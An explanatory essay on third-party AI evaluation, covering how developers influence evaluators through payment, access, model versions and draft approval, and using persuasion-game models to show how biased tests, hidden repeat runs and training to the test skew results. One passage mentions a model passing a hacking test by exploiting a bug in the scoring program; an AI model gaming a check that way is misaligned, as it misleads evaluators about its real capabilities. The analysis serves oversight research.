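# Can AI evaluators with ties to developers be trusted? Visible test design and bias in third-party evaluation

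## Who evaluates AI models, and how a developer can influence them

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model that is run or designed by an organisation other than the model's developer. The developer is the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some of these tests measure ability, such as how many programming problems a model can solve. Others look for danger, such as whether a model would help an amateur grow a pathogen. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) defines evaluation as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society, in order to inform decisions about their use. Regulators, customers, investors and members of the public make those decisions. They could rely on the developer's own tests, but the developer wants to sell the model, while an outside evaluator is supposed to have no stake in the result.

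Designing an evaluation and running it are different activities. A university group may write a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, and leave the developer to run it and announce the score. A testing firm may run tasks that somebody else wrote. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred. A developer can influence either activity.

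### The evaluators

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. One of the largest, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), studies misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking, effects on individuals and society, and how far models can act on their own. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Non-profit evaluators include METR, which is best known for estimating the length of tasks an AI system can finish without help. Universities also run evaluations, such as Princeton's HAL, which compares AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. LMArena, a commercial leaderboard, ranks chatbots by the votes of users who compare answers from two unnamed models. There are also testing firms, such as Irregular, which specialises in security.

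Most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, and only a few see a model before its release. An evaluator testing a public product needs little from the developer beyond an account, which the developer can close. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation at nearly every step.

### One evaluation, from commission to publication

A developer plans to release a model in six weeks and wants an outside opinion on whether criminals could use it to break into computer networks. This example is invented, but the terms in it come from real developers and evaluators.

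The developer first decides whether to use an evaluator and, if so, which one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual routes, in which the developer either opts in to an outside evaluation or commissions and pays for one. The developer controls the terms on both routes. Its choice of evaluator can bias the result even if no evaluator does anything wrong. Suppose that three honest firms, using different methods, would find that the model completes 20, 30 and 45 per cent of a typical set of hacking tasks. A developer that knows how the firms work can hire the one whose method yields 20 per cent. That firm would report its result accurately, but the public would see the most reassuring of the three possible results.

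A developer can also influence an evaluator by paying for the evaluation, an arrangement called developer-pays. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors direct payment or credits for using its models, that some decline, and that no payment depends on the results. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in dangerous areas of biology, asks some developers to cover its costs and takes no money for other assessments. Its public reports disclose which assessments were paid for. These precautions are sensible, but payment can still depend on past results if a developer rehires only the evaluators whose reports it liked. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate can become biased towards the client, consciously or unconsciously.

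Next, the evaluator needs the model. An unreleased model sits on the developer's computers, so the developer decides how much the evaluator sees, and for how long. Brundage and colleagues sort access by depth:

- With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs.
- Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering.
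- White-box access opens up the weights, the numbers that training sets.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, including training data, internal documents and versions that never refuse a request.

A developer can close off a line of inquiry by withholding the access it requires, and an evaluator will usually find less in four days than in four weeks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the two sides agree on access rights beforehand, which makes it harder for a developer to narrow them once a review starts to turn up something worrying. A developer can also choose not to invite the evaluator back. Kalkar and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. These evaluators may see far more than before, but they also work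 on the developer's premises and terms.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes three jobs that a developer may give to outsiders: checking the developer's own tests, applying their own methods, or lending expertise to the developer's staff. An evaluator that only checks the developer's tests works within a framework the developer chose, and may never get to ask about what it leaves out.

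Developers can also influence the tasks by giving evaluators technical help. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI says it gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable because a model does long tasks through a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and retries, and a poor harness makes a capable model look weak. OpenAI's help pushes scores up, which is unflattering in a test for dangerous hacking skills but would flatter the model in a ranking of programming ability, at least if rival developers offered none. A developer's involvement therefore does not always bias a test in its own favour, and readers have to consider the direction of its effect for each test.

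It also matters which model the evaluator tests. In the weeks before a release, a developer may have several snapshots of a model with different safety training and filters. By default, OpenAI provides models that it intends to release or that are ready for production, and it provides versions with fewer safeguards where a test calls for them. SecureBio asks for snapshots as close as possible to the product that people will use, as well as ones without safety filters, which show what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. If the developer keeps training after the test, the report describes a different model from the one people will use. A developer can also enter several versions on a leaderboard and publish only the best result. This practice, called selective submission, works just as well with several tests of one version.

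Developers read the draft before publication. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI require evaluators to submit any publication for written approval, and they treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. SecureBio also shows developers its reports in advance, but only so that they can point out confidential business information. Developers may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. A right to approve a report gives the developer much more control than a right to point things out, but readers often cannot tell which right the developer held, because the contracts are usually confidential too.

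Finally, results often reach the public through the system card, a document the developer writes and publishes with a model to report its evaluations. The developer can reproduce an outside evaluator's findings at length, shrink them to a sentence, or leave out the evaluator's name or the test itself. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's wherever it considers disclosure appropriate, to keep its findings from being taken out of context.

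### Bias, capture and degrees of interest

A developer can deliberately use any of these seven points of influence (the choice of evaluator, payment, access, tasks, version, draft and publication) to get a better result. But a result can also be biased when everyone involved is sincere.

Bias can be deliberate, as when an evaluator drops a category of tasks on which the model looks bad, knowing that a fair test would include it. Unintended bias enters through the many judgement calls in an evaluation. Evaluators must decide whether a model succeeds if it obtains a password by exploiting a bug in the scoring program instead of breaking into the server, whether a model that refuses half the tasks is safe or the measurement has failed, and how many attempts a real attacker would make. Reasonable people can disagree about all of these. An evaluator who likes the developer's staff and hopes to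 work with them again may settle each question in the developer's favour and believe every answer. A penalty for lying may deter deliberate bias, but it won't deter an evaluator who honestly thinks the lenient answer is right.

Capture is an evaluator's drift towards the interests of those it evaluates, through money, access or careers. It builds up over many evaluations, so one slanted report does not amount to capture. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) discusses the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry's infrastructure face an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access. Career plans can have the same effect if testers expect to apply for jobs at the companies whose models they test.

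An evaluator is developer-interested if it is formally separate from the developer but gains when the developer's model does well. Doing well means getting the score the developer wants, which is high on a programming test and usually low on a test for dangerous skills.

Independence is a matter of degree. An older classification divides assessments into first-party (a company examines itself), second-party (the reviewer has a contract with the company) and third-party (the reviewer is more independent). Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, considers these categories too simple. Bogen gives more weight to whether the reviewer wants a lasting relationship with that company or others like it, and to how much control the company has over which systems are reviewed, what questions the reviewer may ask and what the reviewer may disclose.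 The broad sense of "third-party" given at the start of this section includes reviewers under contract, so the label doesn't indicate how much a reviewer stands to gain.

A university group that uses its own grant to test a public model has little at stake. A non-profit that lives on foundation money but runs its tests on a developer's free credits has somewhat more: when Adan and colleagues coded who controls the resources behind an evaluation, they treated philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own and provider credits as only partly so. A firm that earns most of its revenue from two developers has a great deal at stake. Government institutes are harder to place, since an institute may take no money from industry at all and still need a developer's consent to see its next model. (Some evaluators may gain attention or donations from alarming results. That is a bias as well, but it runs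 against the developer.)

### Test design, test content and who can see them

Test design is what a test measures, how the evaluator chooses and scores the tasks, how often it runs the test, and what it reports. Test content is the actual questions, tasks and answer keys. For the hacking test, the design might be 100 tasks in five categories, with ten attempts at each and an eight-hour limit. An attempt would succeed if the model retrieved a hidden password, and the evaluator would report the average success rate. The content would be the 100 deliberately vulnerable servers and their passwords.

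Adan and colleagues similarly distinguish framework authority, the power to decide what counts as harm and how to score it, from content authority, the power to contribute tasks or data within rules set by others. A party can have either power without the other. For example, a developer that wrote none of a test's tasks may still have helped decide whether it covers ransomware.

A test is visible to readers if they know its design when they interpret the result. It is visible to the developer if the developer knows its design or content before the evaluator tests the model, and can train the model for it. In a school exam, for example, parents may know the syllabus and the marking scheme, while pupils do not know the questions. This knowledge helps parents interpret a grade, because a top mark in an exam without algebra is no evidence that their child can do algebra. If the pupils knew the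 questions beforehand, their grades would change and would no longer measure what they had learned.

Advice to evaluators generally favours openness towards readers. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report six things alongside a result: who they are, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, the resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. According to UK AISI's summary of the proposal, evaluators should still withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons or hacking, because sharing them could enable misuse and contaminate later tests.

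Contamination occurs when tasks or answers from a test end up in a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government institutes), suggests keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private to reduce this risk. SecureBio keeps some test content, called a private holdout, from developers so that they cannot train on it, and regularly compares models' scores on the holdout with their scores on its other tasks. A model that does much better on tasks that outsiders have seen may have learned those specific tasks.

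Developers can also read whatever an evaluator publishes for customers and regulators, in time to use it for their next model. This is why it helps to separate a test's design from its content: the evaluator can publish the design and keep the content private. The separation is imperfect, because if the design names five categories of hacking, the developer knows to train its model on those five.

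A published design also doesn't reveal everything about a test. Readers may learn that it contained no ransomware tasks without learning who decided that, or why. If they can see that an evaluator picked tasks on which the model was bound to look good, they can discount the result. If they discount it by the right amount, the evaluator gains nothing from its choice and might as well run a fair test. But readers still can't learn how the model would have done on the tasks that were left out. The evaluator might keep choosing convenient tasks openly, and readers, though not deceived, would know less about the model than they would from a neutral test.

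## Theory: a biased evaluator whose test readers can see

Research on cheating in tests mostly looks at the people who take them. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, are just as suspicious of the people who design them. Their model has three players. A subject takes the test, an evaluator designs it, and society wants to know something about the subject but has to leave the finding-out to the evaluator. A "state" describes the subject in enough detail to separate any two subjects whose difference might matter. Four sets of states then describe an evaluation:

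- I<sub>s</sub> contains the states that society wants to identify.
- I<sub>e</sub> contains the states that the evaluator would like to see pass.
- P contains the states that do pass.
- R contains the states that the subject can reach with the effort it can afford.

In a test of whether an AI model would help criminals break into networks, I<sub>s</sub> contains the models that would give them no real help. I<sub>e</sub> might contain those models plus everything built by the evaluator's largest client. P depends on the tasks and the pass mark, and R contains whatever the developer can build before launch. A dangerous model from that client can then belong to R, I<sub>e</sub> and P but not to I<sub>s</sub>, which means that the developer can build it, the evaluator wants it to pass, and it passes despite the danger to society.

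Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern in grade inflation. At 200 US colleges and universities, A's rose from 15 per cent of letter grades in 1960 to 43 per cent in 2009. Students like high grades, and universities like successful graduates and generous alumni, so neither has much reason to complain. Employers who want to know which graduates excelled do have reason to complain, but they take no part in the grading, so an analysis that included only the test-taker and the tester would find nothing wrong.

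In general, Laufer and colleagues call an evaluation good if the states that pass are exactly the ones society wants, at least among the states a subject is likely to be in. This criterion doesn't include the evaluator's own wishes, so a biased evaluator may still run a good test if it has a reason to. Laufer and colleagues also distinguish evaluators who are open about departing from society's goals from those who hide it. But their sets carry no probabilities or payoffs, so they can't be used to predict which test a biased evaluator would choose once readers could see it, whereas a model from economics can.

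### An evaluator that wants a yes

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask how much a biased party can influence an audience it cannot fool. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the findings honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works and updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a probability. The numbers in their example also work for AI models.

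Suppose that 30 per cent of new models are safe, the rest are unsafe, and nobody can tell which is which without a test. A reader has to approve or reject each one. The reader gains 1 by approving a safe model, loses 1 by approving an unsafe one, and gains nothing by rejecting a model. The reader therefore approves a model if the chance that it is safe is at least 50 per cent. Without a test that chance is only 30 per cent, so the reader rejects every model.

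The evaluator puts weight w on getting the model approved and weight 1 − w on the reader's payoff. At w = 0 it cares only about the reader's payoff, and at w = 1 it cares only about approval, which makes it equivalent to Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. Approval of a safe model is worth w + (1 − w) = 1 to the evaluator, whatever w is. Approval of an unsafe model is worth w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, which is negative if w is below 1/2 and positive if it is above.

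An evaluator with w = 0.4 likes approvals, but it loses 0.2 whenever the reader approves an unsafe model. Its best choice is an honest test, which passes every safe model and fails every unsafe one. The reader approves the 30 per cent that pass and gains 0.3 per model on average. The evaluator would choose the same test if nobody could see the design. A weak enough financial interest in good results therefore does no harm here.

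Now let w be above 1/2, and let the reader see the test. The evaluator would like the reader to approve everything, but a pass from a test that everything passes is worthless. It has to fail some unsafe models to make a pass believable. Call the share of unsafe models that pass q. Out of all models, a fraction 0.3 are safe and pass, and a fraction 0.7q are unsafe and pass. After a pass, the reader's belief that the model is safe is

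0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This equals 0.5 when 0.7q = 0.3, so the evaluator sets q at 3/7. It passes every safe model, because each of those passes adds an approval and makes the other passes more believable. Sixty per cent of models pass, half of them unsafe, and the reader approves them all.

The reader is not deceived, because they know that half of the passing models are unsafe. They approve a passing model because, with equal stakes on both sides, approving it is no worse than rejecting it. (If an indifferent reader might say no, the evaluator can pass slightly fewer unsafe models.) The reader's average gain is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as with no test. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge likewise convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that 70 per cent of all defendants are innocent.

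Bayes' rule constrains the evaluator because the reader's beliefs after the test must average out to the belief before it. Here the reader ends up with a belief of 0.5 about 60 per cent of models and zero about the other 40 per cent, which averages to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that choosing a test amounts to choosing how to spread the reader's beliefs subject to this condition. The evaluator raises the reader's belief to 0.5, the lowest that wins approval, for as many models as possible, and pushes it as low as possible for the rest.

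If the reader sees only "pass" or "fail" and not the test behind it, the evaluator is free to depart from q = 3/7. If the reader approved every model that passed, the evaluator would gain 2w − 1, which is positive, from each additional unsafe model it passed, so it would pass everything. A wary reader foresees this and ignores the pass, but a reader who trusts it approves every model and loses 0.4 on average.

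Finally, suppose the reader can see the test and can commit to rejecting any model that has passed a weak one. The evaluator then runs the honest test, because that gets 30 per cent of models approved, which is worth 0.3 to it, while a laxer test would be worth nothing.

| Evaluator and test | Unsafe models that pass | Models approved | Reader's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| w below 1/2, visible or hidden | none | 30% | 0.3 |
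| w above 1/2, visible | 3/7 | 60% | 0 |
| w above 1/2, hidden, wary reader | all | none | 0 |
| w above 1/2, hidden, trusting reader | all | 100% | −0.4 |
| w above 1/2, visible, reader enforces a standard | none | 30% | 0.3 |

So visibility saves a trusting reader from a loss of 0.4 per model, but a wary reader gains nothing from it. The evaluator's payoff against a wary reader rises from zero to 0.6w once it can show how its test works. A biased evaluator therefore has a good commercial reason to publish its methods, and readers shouldn't take publication as evidence that it is unbiased.

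A standard helps the reader only if the reader will stick to it. Suppose the reader has announced that only honest tests count, but the evaluator still uses a test that passes 2/7 of unsafe models. If a model passes, its chance of being safe is now 0.6, and approving it would gain the reader 0.2 on average. A customer who needs a model this quarter will be tempted to approve it, and an evaluator who expects this will ignore the announcement. The reader needs something that removes the temptation, such as a law or a procurement rule that fixes in advance which tests count.

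*Information Bargaining* (2025) describes the usual assumption that the sender, here the evaluator, chooses a scheme for releasing information before the facts are known and then follows it. An enforceable standard requires the reader to commit too. The standard must also be set at the right level, because the evaluator will be as lenient as it allows. If it allows tests that pass 1/7 of unsafe models, the evaluator will choose such a test, and the reader will gain 0.2 per model instead of 0.3.

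### When the evaluator can depart from the published test

So far the evaluator has faithfully run the test it published. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) drops this assumption. In its model, a sender announces an official procedure for producing a report. With probability c, the institution that writes the report is independent and follows the procedure. Otherwise the sender learns the truth and chooses what the report says. The reader cannot tell which happened. For an AI evaluation, 1 − c could be the chance that a developer with a right to approve the draft gets a fail changed to a pass.

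Apply this to the evaluator with w above 1/2. Safe models always pass. Unsafe ones pass with probability q if the evaluator follows the official test, and with certainty if it doesn't. The overall share of unsafe models that pass is therefore cq + (1 − c). For a pass to persuade the reader, this share can be at most 3/7, as before. Rearranging gives

q ≤ 1 − 4/(7c).

At c = 1 the evaluator can use a test that passes 3/7 of unsafe models (q = 3/7). At c = 0.8 it has to announce a stricter test that passes only 2/7 of them, to make up for the one report in five that is a pass regardless. The reader takes this into account, and 60 per cent of models still get approved. At c = 4/7, about 0.57, the official test has to be flawless. If c is any lower, a pass won't convince the reader even if the official test is flawless, and approvals drop from 60 per cent to none.

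Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They show that whenever the sender and the reader are in conflict, a collapse happens for some starting belief and some level of credibility. It rarely happens near full credibility, so a small chance of interference usually leaves the sender only slightly worse off.

A strict published test may therefore be a sign of weak independence. If one official design passes 3/7 of unsafe models and another passes 2/7, but the evaluator behind the second has c = 0.8, both designs are worth nothing, even though someone comparing them would naturally prefer the second.

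More independence on its own doesn't help the reader in this example either. As c rises from 4/7 to 1, the evaluator relaxes the official test just enough to keep the reader's gain at zero. But if the reader can insist on an official test that no unsafe model passes, only compromised reports let unsafe models through. The reader's average gain is then 0.3 − 0.7(1 − c), which is 0.16 at c = 0.8 and 0.3 at c = 1. So independence helps the reader once a standard can be enforced, and the standard helps more when the evaluator is more independent. A regulator that secured only one of the two could easily conclude that it didn't work.

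This result depends on the reader having only two options. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a firm can make a large investment in a country, a small one or none. The country's leader wants as much investment as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small one earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. If the bank is fully credible, the leader commissions a vague report. The firm invests heavily after good news and a little after bad news, and earns 1/4 on average, no more than it would without the report. If the bank's credibility falls to 2/3, good news from a vague report no longer justifies a large investment, so the leader has to commission a report that reveals the truth. The firm then earns 1/3 on average, even though the leader interferes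 with a third of the reports.

Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. It requires a sender who was using the bad messages to hide something useful. In the safety example, a fail hides nothing, since it already reveals for certain that a model is unsafe. A customer who could reject a model, try it in one department or adopt it everywhere would be more like the firm in the central bank example, and might learn more from an evaluator it trusted less. The benefit is narrow, though, because the firm learns nothing if credibility falls below 2/3.

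When the interference happens also matters. In an earlier version of the paper, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019) let the chance of influence depend on the facts, and found that the sender especially wants the report to be immune to influence when the facts are bad. In the safety example, an evaluator would pass a safe model with or without interference, so how informative a pass is depends only on the evaluator's independence when the model is unsafe. A long record of undisturbed reports on harmless models is therefore little reassurance, and readers need to know what happened when an evaluator had bad news to report.

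At the extreme, the test is public but the result stays private. In *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026), a committee's chair openly chooses a test, sees the outcome alone, and then tells the members whatever she likes. Economists call a statement cheap talk when it can't be checked and making it has no direct consequences for the speaker. If one message made a member more likely to accept than another did, a chair who wanted the project to go ahead would always send it. When she talks to members individually, they therefore learn nothing useful from her messages beyond the fact that she has proposed the project. An evaluator that publishes an excellent protocol but leaves the developer to announce the result has the same problem, so c may be close to zero even though readers can see the design.

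### What a published design leaves out

An evaluator can also follow its published test exactly and mislead readers about how often it ran the test. Suppose that safe models always pass and that an unsafe model passes by luck 10 per cent of the time. A reader who gives a model a 0.3 probability of being safe should raise that to 0.81 after a single pass. But suppose the evaluator secretly runs the test ten times and reports a pass if the model passes any run. If the runs are independent, an unsafe model fails all ten with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent, so it passes at least once about 65 per cent of the time.

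A reader who knew about the ten runs would put the chance that the model is safe at 0.40 and reject it. With these numbers, a reported pass stops being persuasive at the sixth hidden run. Everything the reader saw about the tasks and the scoring was true. The missing fact was the number of attempts, which is part of the test design but easy to leave out of a description of it. (Real runs are seldom fully independent. A model that fails because it lacks some skill will probably go on failing, so repetition inflates the result less than the calculation suggests. It does the most damage when scores are noisy.)

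If readers know the number of hidden runs, they can allow for it. The evaluator could use a test that an unsafe model passes only 5.4 per cent of the time, run it ten times and report the best result. Unsafe models would then pass 3/7 of the time, as in the single visible test. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows more generally that the test whose outcome the sender discloses can look very different from the one-shot optimum, yet the receiver ends up with the same beliefs because the receiver takes the selection into account.

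Selective disclosure is more troublesome when the receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender can run. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender that runs one test whose result is always public, and can then run more tests in private and disclose only the results it likes. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by disclosing that many results, even if the extra tests are uninformative. If only the sender knows the maximum, its ability to persuade depends on whether it could gain from further selective disclosure after the public result.

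In the prosecutor example it could not. After the public test, the judge either knows that the defendant is innocent, and no further evidence can change that, or is already willing to convict. The same is true of the safety test with q = 3/7, so with one run that must be reported, the evaluator can do as well as it would by promising to stop there, even if it can run others in secret. Dai and colleagues contrast this with a receiver who has three possible actions. After a middling public result, the sender can run a test that reveals the truth and disclose it only if the result is favorable. A receiver who suspects this will treat silence as a bad sign. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many tests the sender can run, the sender can no longer do as well as it would by promising to stop. An evaluator could avoid that suspicion by stating in advance how many runs it will make and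 publishing all the results.

Readers can sometimes learn something even when they see much less than the test's design. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, suppose that readers see only how often each message comes up, as when a university publishes its distribution of grades. In one example, 30 per cent of a dealer's used cars are good, and the dealer promises to pass all of these and 3/7 of the bad ones. Buyers can check that 60 per cent of the cars pass, but not which ones. Since the dealer gets more value from keeping a good car than a bad one, it secretly fails every good car and passes an equal number of extra bad ones, which leaves the pass rate at 60 per cent. Buyers anticipate the swap, so no car is sold.

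Lin and Liu then replace the dealer with a school that wants all its students hired but benefits more from placing good ones. The school also passes 60 per cent, but swapping a good student for a weak one would make it worse off, so employers can believe its grades. The evaluator in the safety example resembles the school. It gains 1 from approving a safe model and 2w − 1 from approving an unsafe one, so each swap lowers its payoff by 2(1 − w). As long as it cares about the reader at all, publishing a pass rate of 60 per cent has the same effect as publishing the test, and the reader's gain is still zero.

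This reassurance fails if a pass is worth more to the evaluator when the model is bad. That could happen if good models sold well without a certificate and developers of bad ones were the keenest customers. Detecting a relaxed test from pass rates also requires many models, and dangerous-capability evaluations before release cover few. If an evaluator tests ten models and expects to pass 60 per cent, it will pass eight or more about 17 per cent of the time by chance, so eight passes would be very weak evidence that it had relaxed the test.

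### Pass marks and competing evaluators

In practice, a regulator enforcing a standard would more often have to decide how high to set the pass mark than choose between honest and dishonest tests, as in the safety example. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) work out which pass mark a seller would choose and how it compares with the one that best informs the market.

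Their seller initially doesn't know the quality of its own product. It privately picks a test, sees the result, and decides whether to disclose it. The test may also produce no verifiable result, perhaps because it wasn't finished in time, so if a seller with a bad result stays silent, buyers won't know for sure that it has one. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if it discloses the result, and they pay what they expect the product to be worth given what they have seen. Similarly, when an AI developer publishes no outside evaluation of a new model, its customers can't tell whether nobody did one, it ran late, or it went badly.

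DeMarzo and colleagues show that the seller picks the test that minimises the price of a product whose result is undisclosed. To see why, suppose that buyers expect test A, but silence after test B would be worse news. The seller can secretly switch to B, disclose good results, and stay silent about the rest. Buyers still think the seller used A, so they overpay when it stays silent. This trick stops working only when no other test would make silence worse news.

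A pass/fail test is enough to achieve this if the pass mark equals the price of a product whose seller reports no result. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that a fifth of tests give no result. Under the formula of DeMarzo and colleagues, the seller sets the pass mark at 31. Products that pass sell for 65 and the rest for 31. A product of quality 35 passes and sells for 65, although it is much more like the products that fail. A pass mark of 57 would keep prices as close as possible to true quality, measured by the average squared error. Products that pass would then sell for 78 and the rest for 35, and the pass mark would be midway between these two prices.

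If a regulator forbids any mark below 57, the seller chooses 57. No one has to inspect the seller's motives or make it less self-interested. Similarly, in the safety example, an evaluator with w above 1/2 ran an honest test as soon as laxer ones no longer benefited it. When DeMarzo and colleagues consider tests that cost money, a higher standard discourages some sellers from taking the test, but a modest increase still improves the market's information and reduces total spending on tests.

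DeMarzo and colleagues find that when an outside certifier with a monopoly designs the test, it charges more, tests fewer products and sets a higher pass mark than sellers would choose for themselves. In their numerical example, the mark rises from 43.9 to 46.6 per cent, while the share of sellers who take the test falls from 47 to 30 per cent. Competition for sellers' business therefore need not produce stricter tests. The monopolist's higher mark is a side effect of its high fee rather than a public service, since a seller who discloses no result looks less suspicious when fewer sellers can afford the test. If a regulator raised the standard further, the monopolist might also raise its fee and undo some of the benefit.

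In the safety example, whether competition between evaluators helps depends on what they compete for. If a developer can choose one evaluator and publish only that report, evaluators compete to please developers. The evaluator with the laxest test that readers still accept wins, and the outcome is again q = 3/7. Suppose instead that every evaluator may test every model and publish without permission. Adding evaluators still does not change the outcome if they all have w above 1/2. Once a pass has brought the reader's belief to 0.5 and secured approval, a new finding can only reduce approvals, so none of these evaluators will look for one.

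A single evaluator with w below 1/2 changes the result. It gains by running an honest test on the models that have passed, which exposes the unsafe half and cuts approvals from 60 to 30 per cent. An evaluator that wants the model rejected, perhaps because a rival developer funds it, can also help. After the lax test, half of the passing models are safe and the reader is barely willing to approve. The hostile evaluator can publicly identify a few of the safe ones, which lowers the share of safe models among the rest to just below 0.5, so the reader rejects the rest. A hostile evaluator can use this tactic against any pass that leaves some doubt, so the friendly evaluator's best defence is an honest test, because a pass then leaves no doubt.

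Competing evaluators help if they have different interests, at least one of them can publish bad news, and the developer can't choose whose report readers see. The last two conditions are hard to meet for an unreleased AI model, because the developer controls access and is unlikely to grant it to a rival's evaluator.

### Where AI evaluation departs from the models

The analysis so far assumes the reader knows that 30 per cent of models are safe, but nobody has such a figure for AI models. Suppose the true share is 20 per cent and the reader believes it is 30. The evaluator publishes the test with q = 3/7, and the reader understands it perfectly and approves every model that passes. Only 37 per cent of those models are safe, and the reader loses 0.14 per model tested. Visible test design does not prevent this loss because the reader's error is about the base rate. *Data-Driven Persuasion*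 (Rosenthal, 2025) drops the assumption that both sides know the base rate, but it gives the judge the experience and leaves the prosecutor without it. In AI, by contrast, the evaluator has often seen far more models than the reader has.

The theory also assumes a lot about what readers can do with a published design. Kamenica (2019), a review of the field, notes that the decision-makers in these models understand how the information is generated and respond rationally. A reader who looks at a hundred hacking tasks and cannot tell that the hard ones are missing is in practice in the same position as the trusting reader with a hidden test. Publication protects such readers only if someone competent reads the design for them and they hear what that person found.

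The theory also assumes that a model is either safe or unsafe. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post on the theory's relevance to AI, economist Karthik Tadepalli expects that defining the set of possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. For example, the same model may be harmless in a hospital's billing office and dangerous in the hands of a skilled hacker. The evaluator and the reader may also disagree about what a pass should establish, and a standard is hard to enforce until they agree.

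Evaluators also cannot sort models perfectly, as the honest test does, and a small conflict of interest is harmless only when the sorting is perfect. Suppose the evidence gives a model a 40 per cent chance of being safe. The reader would want to reject it. An evaluator with w = 0.2 gains 0.2 from an approval and loses 0.16 through its concern for the reader, so it prefers to approve the model. With imperfect evidence, the safe threshold of w = 1/2 no longer holds, and even a mild interest in approval biases the evaluator toward approval in borderline cases, which are common in AI evaluations. An enforceable standard must also allow for error, since no one can build a flawless test.

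The equal stakes are another simplification. If the reader loses 9 instead of 1 by approving an unsafe model, it will approve a model only if it believes the probability that the model is safe is at least 0.9. To persuade this reader, the evaluator can pass only about 5 per cent of unsafe models, and it prefers the honest test unless w exceeds 0.9. Readers with a lot to lose thus get stricter tests even without a formal standard, but only if the losses fall on them. A company that buys a model and passes the risk on to its customers or the public will accept the lax test, and the evaluator will design the test for that company.

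Finally, the product stays fixed while the evaluator designs the test. Laufer and colleagues do let a subject change, within a set R of states it can reach. A developer that sees the test before launch can make such a change by training its model for the test, and the published value of q may then no longer describe the models that take it.

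## Theory: what happens when the developer can see the test

A developer that can see a test in advance can prepare for it in two ways. It can train its model on the actual questions, so that the model remembers the answers, or it can concentrate on the kinds of task the test covers and neglect everything else. Replacing the questions stops the first method but not the second, because a model trained hard on English legal questions will also do well on new English legal questions. Truong, Wang, Haber and Koyejo (2026) study the second method in a paper that happens to share its title, *Strategic Evaluation*, with the one by Laufer and colleagues. (A version from June 2026 carries the footer of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to the timetable of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers were still at work in July, so the footer doesn't show that the conference accepted the paper.)

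### The evaluation game

The game has two players, an evaluator and a developer. F is the set of all tasks on which a model's performance matters to society. Each task f has a weight μ(f) for how much it matters, which may be higher if, for instance, people often ask for it. A task can be a single question or the average score on a whole benchmark. Each player is aware of only some of the tasks in F, the evaluator of a subset F<sub>E</sub> and the developer of a subset F<sub>M</sub>. These awareness sets may overlap, and some tasks may lie outside both. Each player can measure performance on only some of the tasks it is aware of, because a usable test needs data. Truong and colleagues are most interested in tasks that the developer knows about and the evaluator doesn't, since developers often have private benchmarks.

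The players move in this order:

1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a rule for choosing tasks, which may involve chance.
2. The developer sees both rules and chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks, runs the test and publishes the score.

The developer's payoff is the published score, while the evaluator's is the model's average performance over all of F, weighted by μ. The evaluator therefore wants what society wants, but can test only part of F.

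Suppose a developer is teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests in English, French, Hindi and Swahili, and the four languages matter equally. The developer has one unit of effort to divide among them. The model's score in each language is the square root of the effort spent on that language, and effort on one language doesn't help with the others.

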